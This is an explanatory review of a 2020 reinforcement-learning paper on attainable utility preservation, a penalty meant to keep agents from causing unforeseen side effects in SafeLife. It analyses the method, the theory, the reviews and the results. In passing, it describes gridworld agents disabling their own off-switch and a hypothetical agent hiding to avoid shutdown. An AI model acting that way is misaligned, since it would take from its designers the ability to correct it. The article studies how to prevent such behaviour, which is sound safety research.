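# "Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020)

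## What problem does the paper address, and what had been tried before?

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* is a paper on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. Alex Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli of Oregon State University released it as a preprint in June 2020, revised it in October, and gave a spotlight talk on it that December at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. They trained an agent to do tasks in a large, randomly generated game and penalized it for actions that changed its ability to pursue one other goal, which it had learned without supervision. The agent did its tasks with modest overhead and avoided many side effects, although nobody had told it what to avoid.

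### Widgets and everything else

Here, a side effect is a change to the environment that the specified reward ignores and the designer would not want. In the paper's example, it is easy to reward a factory robot for each widget it makes, but hard to penalize everything it might wreck along the way, because the list has no obvious end. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a smaller example, in which a robot crossing a room kicks a credit card under the fridge because nobody thought to mention credit cards in the reward.

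Much of this work goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. Designers who foresee this can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but then they also need penalties for damaging the electrical socket and the walls. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the rest, so a tiny gain on the task can outweigh a major disruption elsewhere. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, because the world already partly reflects what people want and an arbitrary change is more likely to make it worse than better.

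People can often state what they want an agent to do, but cannot list everything they want it not to do. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli call this a frame problem, a term from 1960s logic. The original problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains, was how to describe an action's effects in formal logic without also writing down all the mundane things the action leaves unchanged.

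### Value, and how to preserve it for an unknown goal

At each step, an agent observes the state of its world, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that a reward function computes. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones, because a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The SafeLife experiments use γ = 0.97, so a point 23 steps away is worth about half a point now.

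The attainable utility of a state, or its optimal value, is the largest discounted reward an agent could collect from there under a given reward function. This value depends on the reward function as well as the state, so a working lathe raises it greatly if the agent is rewarded for turning table legs but not at all if it is rewarded for standing in a corner. The Q-function gives the discounted reward the agent can expect from taking a particular action now and acting well afterwards. The no-op is the action of doing nothing, against which other actions are compared.

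The designer writes down a primary reward, *R*, but not the true reward, *R*_true, which would capture everything the designer cares about in the setting. If an agent could compute attainable utility under *R*_true, it could avoid actions that lower that utility, which would solve most of the problem. It can't, because *R*_true hasn't been specified.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed a way round this. They observe that designers who see an agent go wrong write a better reward. That works only if the agent can still do well under the new reward, and a robot that has already smashed the expensive equipment cannot. But the equipment could have made many kinds of widget, so smashing it makes many possible goals harder to achieve. Spilled paint does the same to every goal that involves a clean floor. The correct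 goal is probably among those affected, so an agent that keeps its ability to pursue a range of arbitrary goals should tend to keep its ability to pursue the correct one, without knowing which one that is.

The argument depends on the assumption that attainable utilities under different reward functions rise and fall together. Everyday experience suggests that they do, but this needs testing.

### Penalizing change

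An older idea was to reduce an agent's reward when it makes large changes to the world. An impact measure is any formula that scores how much the agent changes the world. The simplest one takes the distance between the current state and the starting state. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent penalized this way would resist every source of change, including the natural course of events and other people's actions. The measure also depends heavily on how the designer represents the state. For example, a spinning fan can be represented as a constant feature of the room or as a continual change in it.

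*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the first flaw in a toy sushi restaurant. A dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent only has to reach a goal square. On a scale where 1 is the best behavior, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with either of two more refined penalties, measured against the starting state, scored 0 because they took the dish off the belt to prevent an irreversible change, the customer eating the sushi.

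Comparing the world with how it would look if the agent had never acted removes that incentive but gives the agent a reason to undo what it was rewarded for. Suppose the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that would otherwise carry it to destruction. In the comparison world the vase is broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. To avoid the repeated penalty, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced a better comparison, between each action and doing nothing (the no-op) at the same step, so that a change counts only once.

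There remains the matter of what to compare. One candidate is whether the agent can still get back to the comparison state, but any irreversible act then incurs the full penalty, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead. It asks, for every state of the world, how much harder that state has become to reach, and averages the losses:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\text{reach}(s'_t, s) - \text{reach}(s_t, s),\ 0\big)$$

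Here *s*_t is the current state, *s*′_t the comparison state, and |*S*| the number of states. The reach of one state from another is 1 if they are the same state, and it shrinks as the agent needs more steps to get there.

A puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test levels on tiny grids, shows the difference. A box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it sideways. In the version used in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the short route earns 45 points and the detour 43, but a hidden score that counts the damage is 35 for the short route and 43 for the detour. Pushing the box into the corner cuts off every state with the box elsewhere, so relative reachability penalizes the short route more heavily.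 Krakovna and colleagues found near-optimal behavior with relative reachability and a score of zero with the cruder measure.

Krakovna and colleagues' method is hard to scale. Their implementation computes reachability between all pairs of states, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of states. Fifty states make 2,500 pairs, and a billion make 10^18. The implementation also needs a simulator to compute the comparison state. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that the exact measure is not tractable beyond gridworlds and suggested using a set of representative states.

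### Attainable utility preservation in gridworlds

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, replaces the list of states with a list of goals. The designer supplies auxiliary rewards unrelated to the task, and the agent receives a penalty whenever an action raises or lowers its attainable utility for any of them compared with doing nothing. In the 2019 experiments, each auxiliary reward assigned every state of the level a random number between 0 and 1.

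They tested the method on five small levels. One was the box puzzle. In the others the agent could:

- bump into a pacing human,
- disable its own off-switch,
- rescue a vase and then put it back on the belt,
- stop a pallet on its way to a human.

An AUP agent that had a perfect model of each level and planned nine steps ahead got the best outcome in all five levels. An ordinary agent failed three of them, and the original form of relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase levels.

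Despite AUP's lead here, the gridworlds gave little reason to prefer its behavior to that of relative reachability. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five gridworlds too if it used the same no-op comparison and counted gains in ability as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues found that both measures handled the box, vase and sushi levels when paired with the stepwise comparison.

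The method used 30 random rewards by default, but five were enough in the box level. If attainable utilities for different goals were unrelated, one would expect to draw an enormous number of random rewards before one happened to resemble "do not wedge the box in the corner". The result therefore supports the method's assumption that these utilities are related, at least in a world that small.

A model-free version of AUP, which learned everything from experience, failed only the off-switch level. Its penalty compares disabling the switch with doing nothing for one step, and this comparison can miss effects that arrive later. Shutdown comes two steps into the episode, so an agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch on the next. For an auxiliary reward that pays one point per step for staying on, the penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1. If the comparison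 were with an actual shutdown, the penalty would be 250 at the discount factor used there.

AUP looked like the better candidate for larger worlds because it avoids the sum over pairs of states. But the 2019 version could not handle them either, because the agent kept a table for each auxiliary reward, with an entry for every action in every state, and each reward required a separate random number for every state. Storing all these values is feasible with a few dozen states.

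### SafeLife

The larger world came from Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*. They worked at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and worried that methods tuned on a few small, hand-made levels would merely overfit to them. Their test suite generates its levels at random and builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At every time step, each cell looks to its eight neighbors:

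- a dead cell with exactly three living neighbors comes alive,
- a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbors dies,
- every other cell stays as it is.

These rules produce patterns that stay still, patterns that oscillate and patterns that travel. Many of them are fragile. For example, four living cells around one empty cell form a stable diamond, but if one living cell is removed, the whole pattern disappears in two steps under Conway's rules alone.

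SafeLife puts an agent on the board, along with walls, crates that the agent can push, trees that never die, and an exit. Some levels contain spawners, which keep creating new living cells at random. The board wraps around, so an agent that walks off the right edge reappears on the left. The agent sees a 25 by 25 block of cells centered on itself. PyPI's *Safety benchmarks for reinforcement learning*, the software's documentation page, lists nine actions: moving in four directions, creating or destroying a living cell on any of four sides, and the no-op. The eight cells around the agent freeze while it stands there, so it can disrupt an oscillating pattern just by walking past.

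Under the rules of SafeLife 1.0, the agent earns three points for each living cell it adds to a blue goal square, one for each red cell it removes and one for reaching the exit. Green cells count for nothing. They often lie next to the goals or tangled up with them, and an agent that cares only for points will tend to plough through. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used four kinds of level:

| Task | What earns reward | Surroundings |
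|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Creating cells on blue squares | Some green patterns |
| append-still | Creating cells on blue squares | More green patterns |
| append-spawn | Creating cells on blue squares | Green patterns, plus yellow cells from random spawners |
| prune-still-easy | Removing red cells | Some green patterns |

The side effect score measures how far the green patterns at the end of an episode differ from what they would have been without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley compute it by running a copy of the starting board, with no agent on it, for as long as the episode lasted. They then run both boards for another 1,000 steps and record how often each square holds a green cell. The score is the Wasserstein-1 distance (or earth mover's distance) between the two records, which is the smallest total penalty for rearranging one into the other, so zero is the best possible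 score. Shifting a cell by one square adds about 0.2, shifting it by five adds about 0.76, and a cell that has vanished adds 1. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4, roughly as much as losing a pattern of four cells.

Wainwright and Eckersley insist that the score is for testing only. If a designer gave the agent the score during training, or penalized contact with green cells directly, the designer would be specifying the side effect in advance, and the results would not show how the agent handles unforeseen side effects.

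SafeLife is harder than the gridworlds in almost every way. Each gridworld had dozens of states, no randomness, a fixed layout and a single side effect to avoid, usually an immediate one. A SafeLife level has at least billions of states (a 26 by 26 board whose cells are only alive or dead already allows about 10^203 arrangements) and many opportunities to do damage. Spawners cause some random changes that the agent has no part in, and a single careless step can start a collapse that continues long after the agent has moved on. A level has too many states for anyone to fill in a table of values or draw a random number for each one.

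## How does the method work, step by step?

AUP leaves the training algorithm alone and changes the reward, by subtracting the penalty from the primary reward at every step:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i^*(s,a) - Q_i^*(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* the action, ∅ the no-op and *n* the number of auxiliary rewards. The penalty is an average over those rewards. *Q*\*_i is the Q-function for auxiliary reward *R*_i, and it assumes optimal actions after the first one. The weight λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the task reward. By default, Turner and colleagues use one auxiliary reward in SafeLife, so the weighted penalty is λ times one absolute difference.

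The agent can avoid the penalty at any step by doing nothing, because the two Q-values are then the same. As in the gridworlds, each step's comparison starts from the current state, so the agent is penalized only once for breaking a pattern.

The penalty measures only differences in future auxiliary reward. Each auxiliary reward depends only on the current state, so both Q-values include the same immediate reward, which the subtraction cancels. This leaves γ times the difference between the optimal values of the states that follow. When a reader asked in the comments on the paper's announcement how the method would do with auxiliary Q-functions that had a discount factor of zero, Turner replied that the penalty would vanish.

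Because the formula takes absolute values, it penalizes the agent for gains in ability as well as losses. Penalizing gains needs some justification, since there seems to be no harm in an agent becoming better able to do the right thing. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), an early version of the gridworld paper, justifies it with the case of shutdown. Suppose that an agent is about to be shut down unless it hides. Hiding greatly raises its attainable utility for almost every goal compared with being off, so a penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding. The agent would still be able to pursue the correct goal, but its designers could no longer correct the agent.

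The 2019 formula also divided the penalty by the agent's Q-value for doing nothing, summed over the auxiliary rewards, which kept λ comparable across different sets of auxiliary rewards. The 2020 formula omits this division, so doubling an auxiliary reward doubles its penalty. A value of λ that works for one auxiliary reward may therefore be far too strong or too weak for another.

### Why the old auxiliary rewards do not carry over

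The gridworld rewards, which assign a random number to every state, would not work in SafeLife, even if a program generated each number only when the agent reached that state. The agent could not learn the Q-function, so the penalty would be noise. Two boards that differ by one cell would have unrelated rewards, so the agent could not use experience with one to predict the reward of the other, and it hardly ever sees the same board twice. As Turner notes in the blog post *Attainable Utility Preservation*, which describes a preliminary version of the SafeLife experiments, any one of millions of states could be the best for such a reward.

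A learnable reward has to vary in some orderly way with what the agent sees. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli got such a reward from a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and restore it. The encoder turns a game screen into a short code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the screen from that code. The two train together, without labeled data, to make the rebuilt screen resemble the original. By default the code is a single number, which is used as the auxiliary reward.

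### Three phases of training

In the first phase, an agent takes 100,000 steps, choosing actions uniformly at random, and Turner and colleagues keep the screens it sees. They divide the steps equally among the levels in the curriculum, the fixed set of generated levels on which one agent trains. With the default eight levels, each gets 12,500 steps. A full screen has 350 by 350 pixels in three color channels, or 367,500 numbers, so they first shrink it by averaging neighboring pixels and convert it to grayscale.

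They then train the autoencoder on these screens. It is a continuous Bernoulli autoencoder, which models each pixel with a probability distribution suited to brightness values anywhere between 0 and 1. The appendix gives the length of training as 100 epochs (passes through the stored screens) in the text but 50 in the table of settings. After training, they use only the encoder.

The autoencoder reduces a whole board to one number, which can't hold much information about it. A commenter on Turner and colleagues' announcement worried that the autoencoder would miss small but important changes, so the Q-values would barely move and the penalty would be tiny. Turner replied that he didn't understand the autoencoder well enough to make a prediction, except that he expected smaller changes in attainable utility to be harder to detect.

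The second phase takes 1 million steps. The agent ignores the SafeLife task and learns to maximize the encoder's output, which serves as its reward. It trains with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy through small, limited changes. PPO normally learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each state. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli modified it to make a separate estimate for each action, which gives them the auxiliary Q-function. The method uses these learned estimates in place of the perfect player's Q-values that the formula specifies.

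The third phase takes the remaining 3.9 million steps. A new agent starts from scratch and learns the actual task with PPO, using the AUP reward. The auxiliary Q-function is now frozen. At each step the program looks up its values for the chosen action and for the no-op, and subtracts λ times the gap from the points the agent has earned. Over the course of this phase λ rises in a straight line from 0.001 to 0.1. (One passage on the paper's further tests gives 0.01 as the starting value, but the rest of the paper gives 0.001.)

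The three phases add up to 5 million steps, the same number that an agent trained with ordinary PPO gets. On two tasks the schedule differs:

- **append-still:** every agent gets an extra million steps.
- **append-spawn:** the AUP agent spends 2 million steps of the third phase on append-still-easy levels and the last 1.9 million on the task itself. The autoencoder and the auxiliary Q-function train on both tasks.

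One AUP run took 8 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), compared with 6 for ordinary PPO. Turner and colleagues attribute the extra time to preprocessing. The agent's policy takes SafeLife's compact internal description of the board as input, but the auxiliary networks need an image of the board that has been rendered and shrunk. No run needed more than 3 gigabytes of graphics memory.

### What is random about the auxiliary reward

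The paper's abstract describes the auxiliary reward as randomly generated. In the default setup, though, the reward is the output of a trained encoder rather than a draw from a distribution of possible rewards, and its randomness comes from the random exploration and the details of the training. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli use random weights only with longer codes of 4, 16 or 64 numbers. They draw a weight between 0 and 1 for each number and use the weighted sum as the reward. The preliminary version in *Attainable Utility Preservation* did this with a code of 16 numbers.

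They also built AUP_proj, a variant without an encoder, as a comparison. Its auxiliary reward is a weighted sum of the pixels in the shrunken screen (a random projection), with weights drawn at random at the start of training. Since it has no autoencoder to train, it skips the first phase and trains on the task for 4 million steps.

| Version | Auxiliary reward | Where chance enters |
|---|---|---|
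| Gridworld AUP | A separate number for every state | Every number |
| SafeLife AUP, default | The encoder's one-number code | Exploration and training |
| SafeLife AUP, longer codes | Weighted sum of the code's numbers | Exploration, training and the weights |
| AUP_proj | Weighted sum of pixels | The weights |

A random number for every state contains no information about the level, whereas an encoder has learned something about how the screens in these particular levels vary, even though its training didn't specify which variations matter.

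AUP and AUP_proj may differ in more than the encoder. The paper's table of settings lists a λ of 0.001 for AUP_proj, without the rise to 0.1 that AUP has. If λ stayed at 0.001 throughout, it ended up a hundred times smaller than AUP's. This could be reasonable, because a sum over many pixels is probably much larger than the encoder's output, and the formula no longer corrects for size. But a comparison of the two methods would then also depend on how well each λ suited its reward.

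### A worked example

The Q-values below are invented, and the two values of λ are those at the beginning and end of the third phase.

| Action | Auxiliary Q-value | Gap from no-op | Penalty at λ = 0.001 | Penalty at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step onto an empty square | 11.8 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| Destroy a green pattern | 7.0 | 5.0 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

An action that raised the Q-value from 12 to 17 would cost as much as destroying the pattern.

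Suppose that the pattern stands between the agent and a blue square, where a new cell earns three points. Going round takes four extra steps. At γ = 0.97, a four-step delay reduces the value of the three points by 0.34, to 2.66. Early in training, the penalty for the shortcut through the pattern is only 0.005, so the shortcut is the better choice. By the end, that penalty is 0.5, while the detour loses only 0.42, with 0.34 from the delay and 0.08 from penalties for the four extra harmless steps. With these numbers, the detour becomes the better choice once λ passes about 0.08, roughly four-fifths of the way through the third phase.

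The penalty applies to useful changes too. Creating the cell on the blue square might also shift the auxiliary Q-value by 5 and incur a penalty of 0.5, but it earns three points, while destroying the green pattern earns nothing in itself. *Attainable Utility Preservation* gives essentially this explanation: many significant changes are hard to undo, but the primary reward compensates for those the task requires, so the penalty mainly discourages unnecessary ones.

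The example also helps explain why λ starts so low. A new agent does not yet know how to earn points. If λ were 0.1 from the start, the agent would be penalized for many of the things it tried and would seldom earn points, while standing still would bring no penalty. Turner and colleagues warn that when the penalty for side effects is too large, the agent has no time to adapt its policy and ends up doing nothing. Raising λ gradually lets the agent learn the task first, and then pushes it to earn the same points with less disruption.

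### What the theory supports

The final paper contains one mathematical result about the penalty, Proposition 1. Suppose an agent can get from state *s* to state *s*′ with certainty in *k*₁ steps, and back again with certainty in *k*₂. Then for every reward function with values between 0 and 1,

$$\big|V_R^*(s) - V_R^*(s')\big| \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma^{\max(k_1,k_2)}}{1-\gamma} \;<\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

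where *V*\*_R is the attainable utility under reward *R*. The proof is short. An agent in *s* can always walk to *s*′ and carry on from there. At worst it earns nothing on the way, so it gets at least γ^*k*₁ times the value of *s*′. That value cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), the worth of earning 1 at every step forever, and this limits how far *s* can fall behind *s*′. The same argument works in the other direction.

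At γ = 0.97, the bound is 1 for two states one step apart and about 8.75 for two states ten steps apart, and it stays below 33.3 at any distance. The largest possible penalty is the bound multiplied by λ and by γ, where the factor of γ appears because the states being compared are those that follow the action and the no-op. At λ = 0.1, the largest penalty is about 0.1 points for one step and 0.85 for ten. Since 0.85 is more than a quarter of the reward for filling a blue square, the bound guarantees a small penalty only for actions that the agent can undo within a few steps.

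Turner and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from the result. They write that AUP in theory "applies penalty in proportion to irreversibility", and give the example of an agent that moves crates about and could put them back later. The proposition supports the example if putting the crates back takes only a few steps. It does not support the general statement, because it sets only an upper limit on the penalty. This shows that easily reversed actions get light penalties, but not that irreversible ones get heavy penalties. For instance, if an auxiliary reward does not depend on some corner of the board, an agent could permanently destroy a pattern there without penalty, as long as the pattern did not affect the rest of the board. When Turner introduces the formula in his dissertation, he says more carefully that it shows the penalty is light for easily reversible actions.

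Its conditions also fit SafeLife imperfectly. On levels with spawners, new cells appear at random, so an agent can rarely be sure of returning to exactly the same board. The paper also doesn't describe restricting the encoder's output to the range from 0 to 1, and a wider range would raise the limit proportionally.

The version submitted to NeurIPS had a longer theory section, with three theorems. One was that penalties for movement are small, and another was that penalties for changes in power are large. Power means the agent's attainable utility averaged over many reward functions. Three of the five reviewers criticized this section. One did not find it illuminating at all, and another thought it added little insight into the experiments. The third asked what "small" and "large" meant. The upper bound in the movement theorem was 1 only where the agent could get between the relevant states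 with certainty. In general it was 1/(1 − γ), which is at least 20 once γ exceeds 0.95. This reviewer also saw no reason why the lower bound in the power theorem should be large. The meta-review recommended acceptance on the strength of the experiments and passed on a suggestion to drop the section and use the space for experimental details and related work. The final version has only the one proposition, in an appendix.

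The theorem on power, which Turner included again in his dissertation, was meant to supply the missing half of the argument, a reason to expect heavy penalties for destruction. If an action lowers the agent's average attainable utility from 20 to 15, then the average absolute change across all the reward functions must be at least 5. This is sound, but it concerns an average over many auxiliary rewards, and the SafeLife agent has only one. An action can greatly reduce an agent's power without affecting its ability to pursue that one goal. In the submitted version, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli said they believed that a loss of power usually lowers attainable utility for any single auxiliary reward as well. A reviewer asked why they believed that, which the theorem does not explain.

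## What did the experiments show?

AUP agents caused fewer side effects than agents trained with ordinary PPO on all four SafeLife tasks, with a reduction of about a quarter on one task and nearly three-quarters on another. They earned more reward on two tasks, about the same on prune-still-easy and less on append-still. But the results seem to depend heavily on which levels SafeLife generates, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli could not explain why some settings worked and others failed.

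### The comparison

Turner and colleagues compared five conditions:

- PPO, which learns from the task reward alone,
- DQN (deep Q-network), another standard algorithm, which also learns from the task reward alone,
- AUP, with the encoder's output as its auxiliary reward,
- AUP_proj, with a random weighted sum of pixels instead,
- Naive, which trains with PPO but loses points when cells differ from their values at the start of the level.

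The Naive penalty comes from Wainwright and Eckersley, who tried it at several strengths. At the one they preferred, an agent loses one point for each cell it changes and gets the point back if it restores the cell. Cells that contain the agent or its goals don't count. An agent that wipes out a four-cell pattern therefore loses four points, more than the three it earns for filling a blue square.

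For each task, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli generated four curricula of eight levels each. They trained each condition on each curriculum with five random seeds, according to the paper, but the announcement by Turner and colleagues gives three. They tuned the settings only on append-still-easy, which makes the other three tasks a fairer test.

Turner and colleagues also tested every agent on the levels it had trained on. The submitted paper did not make this clear, and a reviewer asked them to specify it. An agent that has spent millions of steps on eight levels may have learned a safe route through each, so the main results don't show how careful it would be on new levels. SafeLife includes 100 fixed benchmark levels of each type for testing this. Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, tested their agents on 100 levels kept out of training.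 Their results don't show how AUP would do on new levels, because they used a different method, which learns from SafeLife's own measure of side effects.

### Results on the four tasks

The percentages below compare AUP with PPO at the end of training.

| Task | AUP's side effects | AUP's reward | Naive compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% of PPO's | Higher than PPO's | Similar side effects, less reward |
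| prune-still-easy | About 75% of PPO's | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-still | 63% of PPO's | Lower than PPO's | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-spawn | 39% of PPO's | 111% of PPO's | Usually no reward at all |

AUP did best on append-still-easy, the task used for tuning. PPO took about 2 million steps to converge there. AUP did not start the task until step 1.1 million, but it matched PPO by step 2.5 million and overtook it by step 2.8 million. DQN learned more slowly but eventually earned more reward than either. AUP_proj earned about as much as Naive and caused about as many side effects as DQN, which has no penalty.

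On append-still, AUP reduced side effects, but its agents earned less reward than PPO or DQN agents. Their episodes were also longer, averaging about 780 steps compared with 472 for PPO. AUP_proj did slightly worse than AUP on both reward and side effects. On prune-still-easy, AUP_proj was no better than PPO on either measure.

Naive had fewer side effects than AUP on two of the three tasks without spawners, and about as few on the third. Only the agent changes anything in these levels, and many of the cells it might disturb are green, so penalizing every change is close to penalizing the side effect score itself. But Naive also penalizes harmless changes, such as moving a crate that the agent could put back, and it earned less reward than AUP on every task.

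When spawners are present, change is a poor measure of the damage an agent does, because Naive also penalizes the agent for the yellow cells that spawners create. Wainwright and Eckersley had already seen this problem with the same kind of penalty. The random penalties obscured the task reward, and an agent in an otherwise empty area preferred to destroy the spawners rather than let them make new patterns. On append-spawn, Naive agents wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

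AUP compares the agent's actions with the no-op, so it does not automatically penalize the agent for what the spawners do. Its advantage matters most on this task, because no simple penalty on change would have worked. AUP agents earned 11% more reward than PPO agents, finished in 67% of the time and disturbed less than half as many green cells.

Turner and colleagues contradict themselves about how well AUP_proj did on append-spawn. They first write that AUP_proj and DQN both did extremely poorly, but later that AUP_proj matched AUP's reward and had 48% fewer side effects than PPO. The first statement is probably left over from the submitted version, in which AUP_proj failed to learn this task. In the final paper's discussion, they also describe append-spawn as the task on which AUP_proj worked well.

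The gains in reward contrast with an earlier result from Wainwright and Eckersley, who found that their penalty almost always reduced performance and described a trade-off between performance and safety. A penalty can't increase the task reward of a perfect agent, which already earns as much as possible. But a trained agent may be far from perfect, and the penalty may happen to push it towards a better policy. PPO clearly had room to improve on append-still-easy, where both AUP and DQN earned more.

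### How much depends on the levels

The paper gives two quite different results for append-still-easy. In the main comparison, AUP had 27.8% of PPO's side effects and earned more reward. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli also ran a parameter sweep, varying one or two settings at a time. The sweep included the default settings, so it amounts to a second run of the same experiment. In this second run, AUP had a side effect score of 2.19 and PPO 4.25, so AUP had just over half of PPO's side effects, and it earned 98% of PPO's reward.

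The sweep used five seeds on each of three curricula and averaged the last 100 episodes, while the main comparison used four curricula and smoothed learning curves. The difference in averaging alone is unlikely to double the ratio. The levels are a more likely cause, since Turner and colleagues reported a lot of variance between sets of levels and listed how often this variance makes AUP do relatively worse as an open question. If most of the variation comes from the levels, extra seeds on the same curriculum add little information, and each average in the main comparison comes from only four independent samples.

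The version of the paper submitted to NeurIPS had another set of results, from three sets of levels per task. On append-still-easy, AUP had less than a twentieth of PPO's side effects. On append-still, AUP's episodes were about half as long as PPO's, while in the final version they are 65% longer. The levels may not be the only cause of these differences, because the submitted version gives the final λ as 0.01 in its main text and 0.1 in its appendix. AUP had fewer side effects than PPO in both versions, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

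Two reviewers were suspicious of the submitted results. One pointed out that the learning curves overlapped a good deal. The other noticed that AUP's side effect score at its default setting was about zero in the sweep but visibly above zero in the learning curve. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli replied that the sweep showed only the last episode, while the curves showed a rolling average.

Each disturbed pattern accounts for about 4 points. Going by the absolute scores, the PPO agents in the final sweep disturbed roughly one pattern per episode and the AUP agents about one every two episodes.

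A reviewer also asked whether an agent trained for longer might overfit to its single auxiliary reward and cause more side effects. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli continued three seeds on each task from 5 million to 15 million steps. AUP's side effect score fell by 24% on append-still-easy, 53% on append-still and 12% on prune-still-easy, but rose by 17% on append-spawn. They concluded that AUP does not overfit, which is reasonable for the three tasks without spawners. With only three seeds, the rise on append-spawn could be noise or a real deterioration. They gave no figures for PPO over the same period, so we can't tell whether AUP's advantage over it grew or shrank.

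### Changing the settings

The sweep covers only append-still-easy. Part of it varies the number of levels in the curriculum and the length of the encoder's code. Each cell below gives the side effect score, where lower is better, followed by the reward.

| Levels in the curriculum | PPO | AUP, one-number code | AUP, 16-number code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.25 / 31.4 | 2.19 / 30.9 | 2.91 / 35.4 |
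| 16 | 4.45 / 31.6 | 2.89 / 25.3 | 4.25 / 28.1 |
| 32 | 4.12 / 33.5 | 3.01 / 25.5 | 3.93 / 29.3 |
| A new level every episode | 5.04 / 32.1 | 3.93 / 26.1 | 3.95 / 32.0 |

AUP's advantage over PPO shrank as the number of levels grew. With the default one-number code, AUP caused 48% fewer side effects than PPO on eight levels, 35% fewer on 16, 27% fewer on 32 and 22% fewer when every episode took place on a new level. Its reward fell from 98% of PPO's on eight levels to about 80% in the other three cases.

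The bottom row is the paper's closest equivalent to a test on unfamiliar levels, because the agent never sees a level twice and so can't memorize any. With a 16-number code, AUP matched PPO's reward and had 22% fewer side effects. This is a real improvement, but much smaller than the headline figures.

In the submitted version, Turner and colleagues blamed the decline on PPO, saying it has trouble generalizing to many levels. A reviewer objected that PPO on its own showed no significant decline. The final figures support this, since PPO earned slightly more with new levels than with eight. In the final paper, Turner and colleagues blamed the encoder instead. A one-number code may be too short to describe many different levels, which would make the auxiliary reward noisy and hard to learn. The rewards in the table fit this explanation, because on 16 or more levels the agent always earned more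 with the longer code.

Longer codes generally made the side effect scores worse, which is harder to explain because a code with more numbers can hold more information about the board. Turner and colleagues found that the agent had more trouble learning the auxiliary rewards based on longer codes, so the Q-functions used to calculate the penalty were probably poor. As one reviewer pointed out, this makes it impossible to tell whether longer codes are worse in themselves or just harder to learn from. Longer codes may also change the typical size of the auxiliary reward, and so the strength of the penalty.

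Even with its worst code length, AUP had a lower side effect score than PPO for every number of levels. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli therefore write that AUP "robustly beats PPO on side effect score", but the margin was sometimes small. On 32 levels, AUP with a 64-number code scored 4.05 against PPO's 4.12, a difference of 2%.

The rest of the sweep varies the number of auxiliary rewards and the final value of λ, with eight levels and a one-number code.

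| Setting | Side effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Default: one auxiliary reward, final λ of 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| Two auxiliary rewards | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| Four auxiliary rewards | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| Eight auxiliary rewards | 1.27 | 0.2 |
| Final λ of 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| Final λ of 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| Final λ of 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

Raising λ makes the agent safer mostly by making it do less. At 0.5, the agent caused 55% fewer side effects than at the default but also earned 61% less reward. At 5, it stopped moving and so got a perfect side effect score. Similarly, Miret and colleagues found that an agent with a simple penalty caused very few side effects on a pruning task with spawners but could not do the task. A low side effect score therefore means little unless the agent also earns a good reward.

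The sweep includes no final values of λ between 0.1 and 0.5, so it does not show at what value the reward begins to fall. A designer with a new task would need to find a workable value without using the side effect score, because the premise is that the side effects are unknown in advance.

### Why would one auxiliary reward be enough?

Turner and colleagues offer two explanations for AUP's success, one for the drop in side effects and one for the gains in reward.

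Turner and colleagues suspect that attainable utilities for different goals rise and fall together, as the method assumes, so destroying a pattern lowers many of them at once. If so, penalizing changes in almost any auxiliary reward's attainable utility would discourage the agent from most kinds of destruction, and a single auxiliary reward could be enough. As indirect support, they cite earlier work in which one network learned to predict values for many different goals, which would be easier if those values were related.

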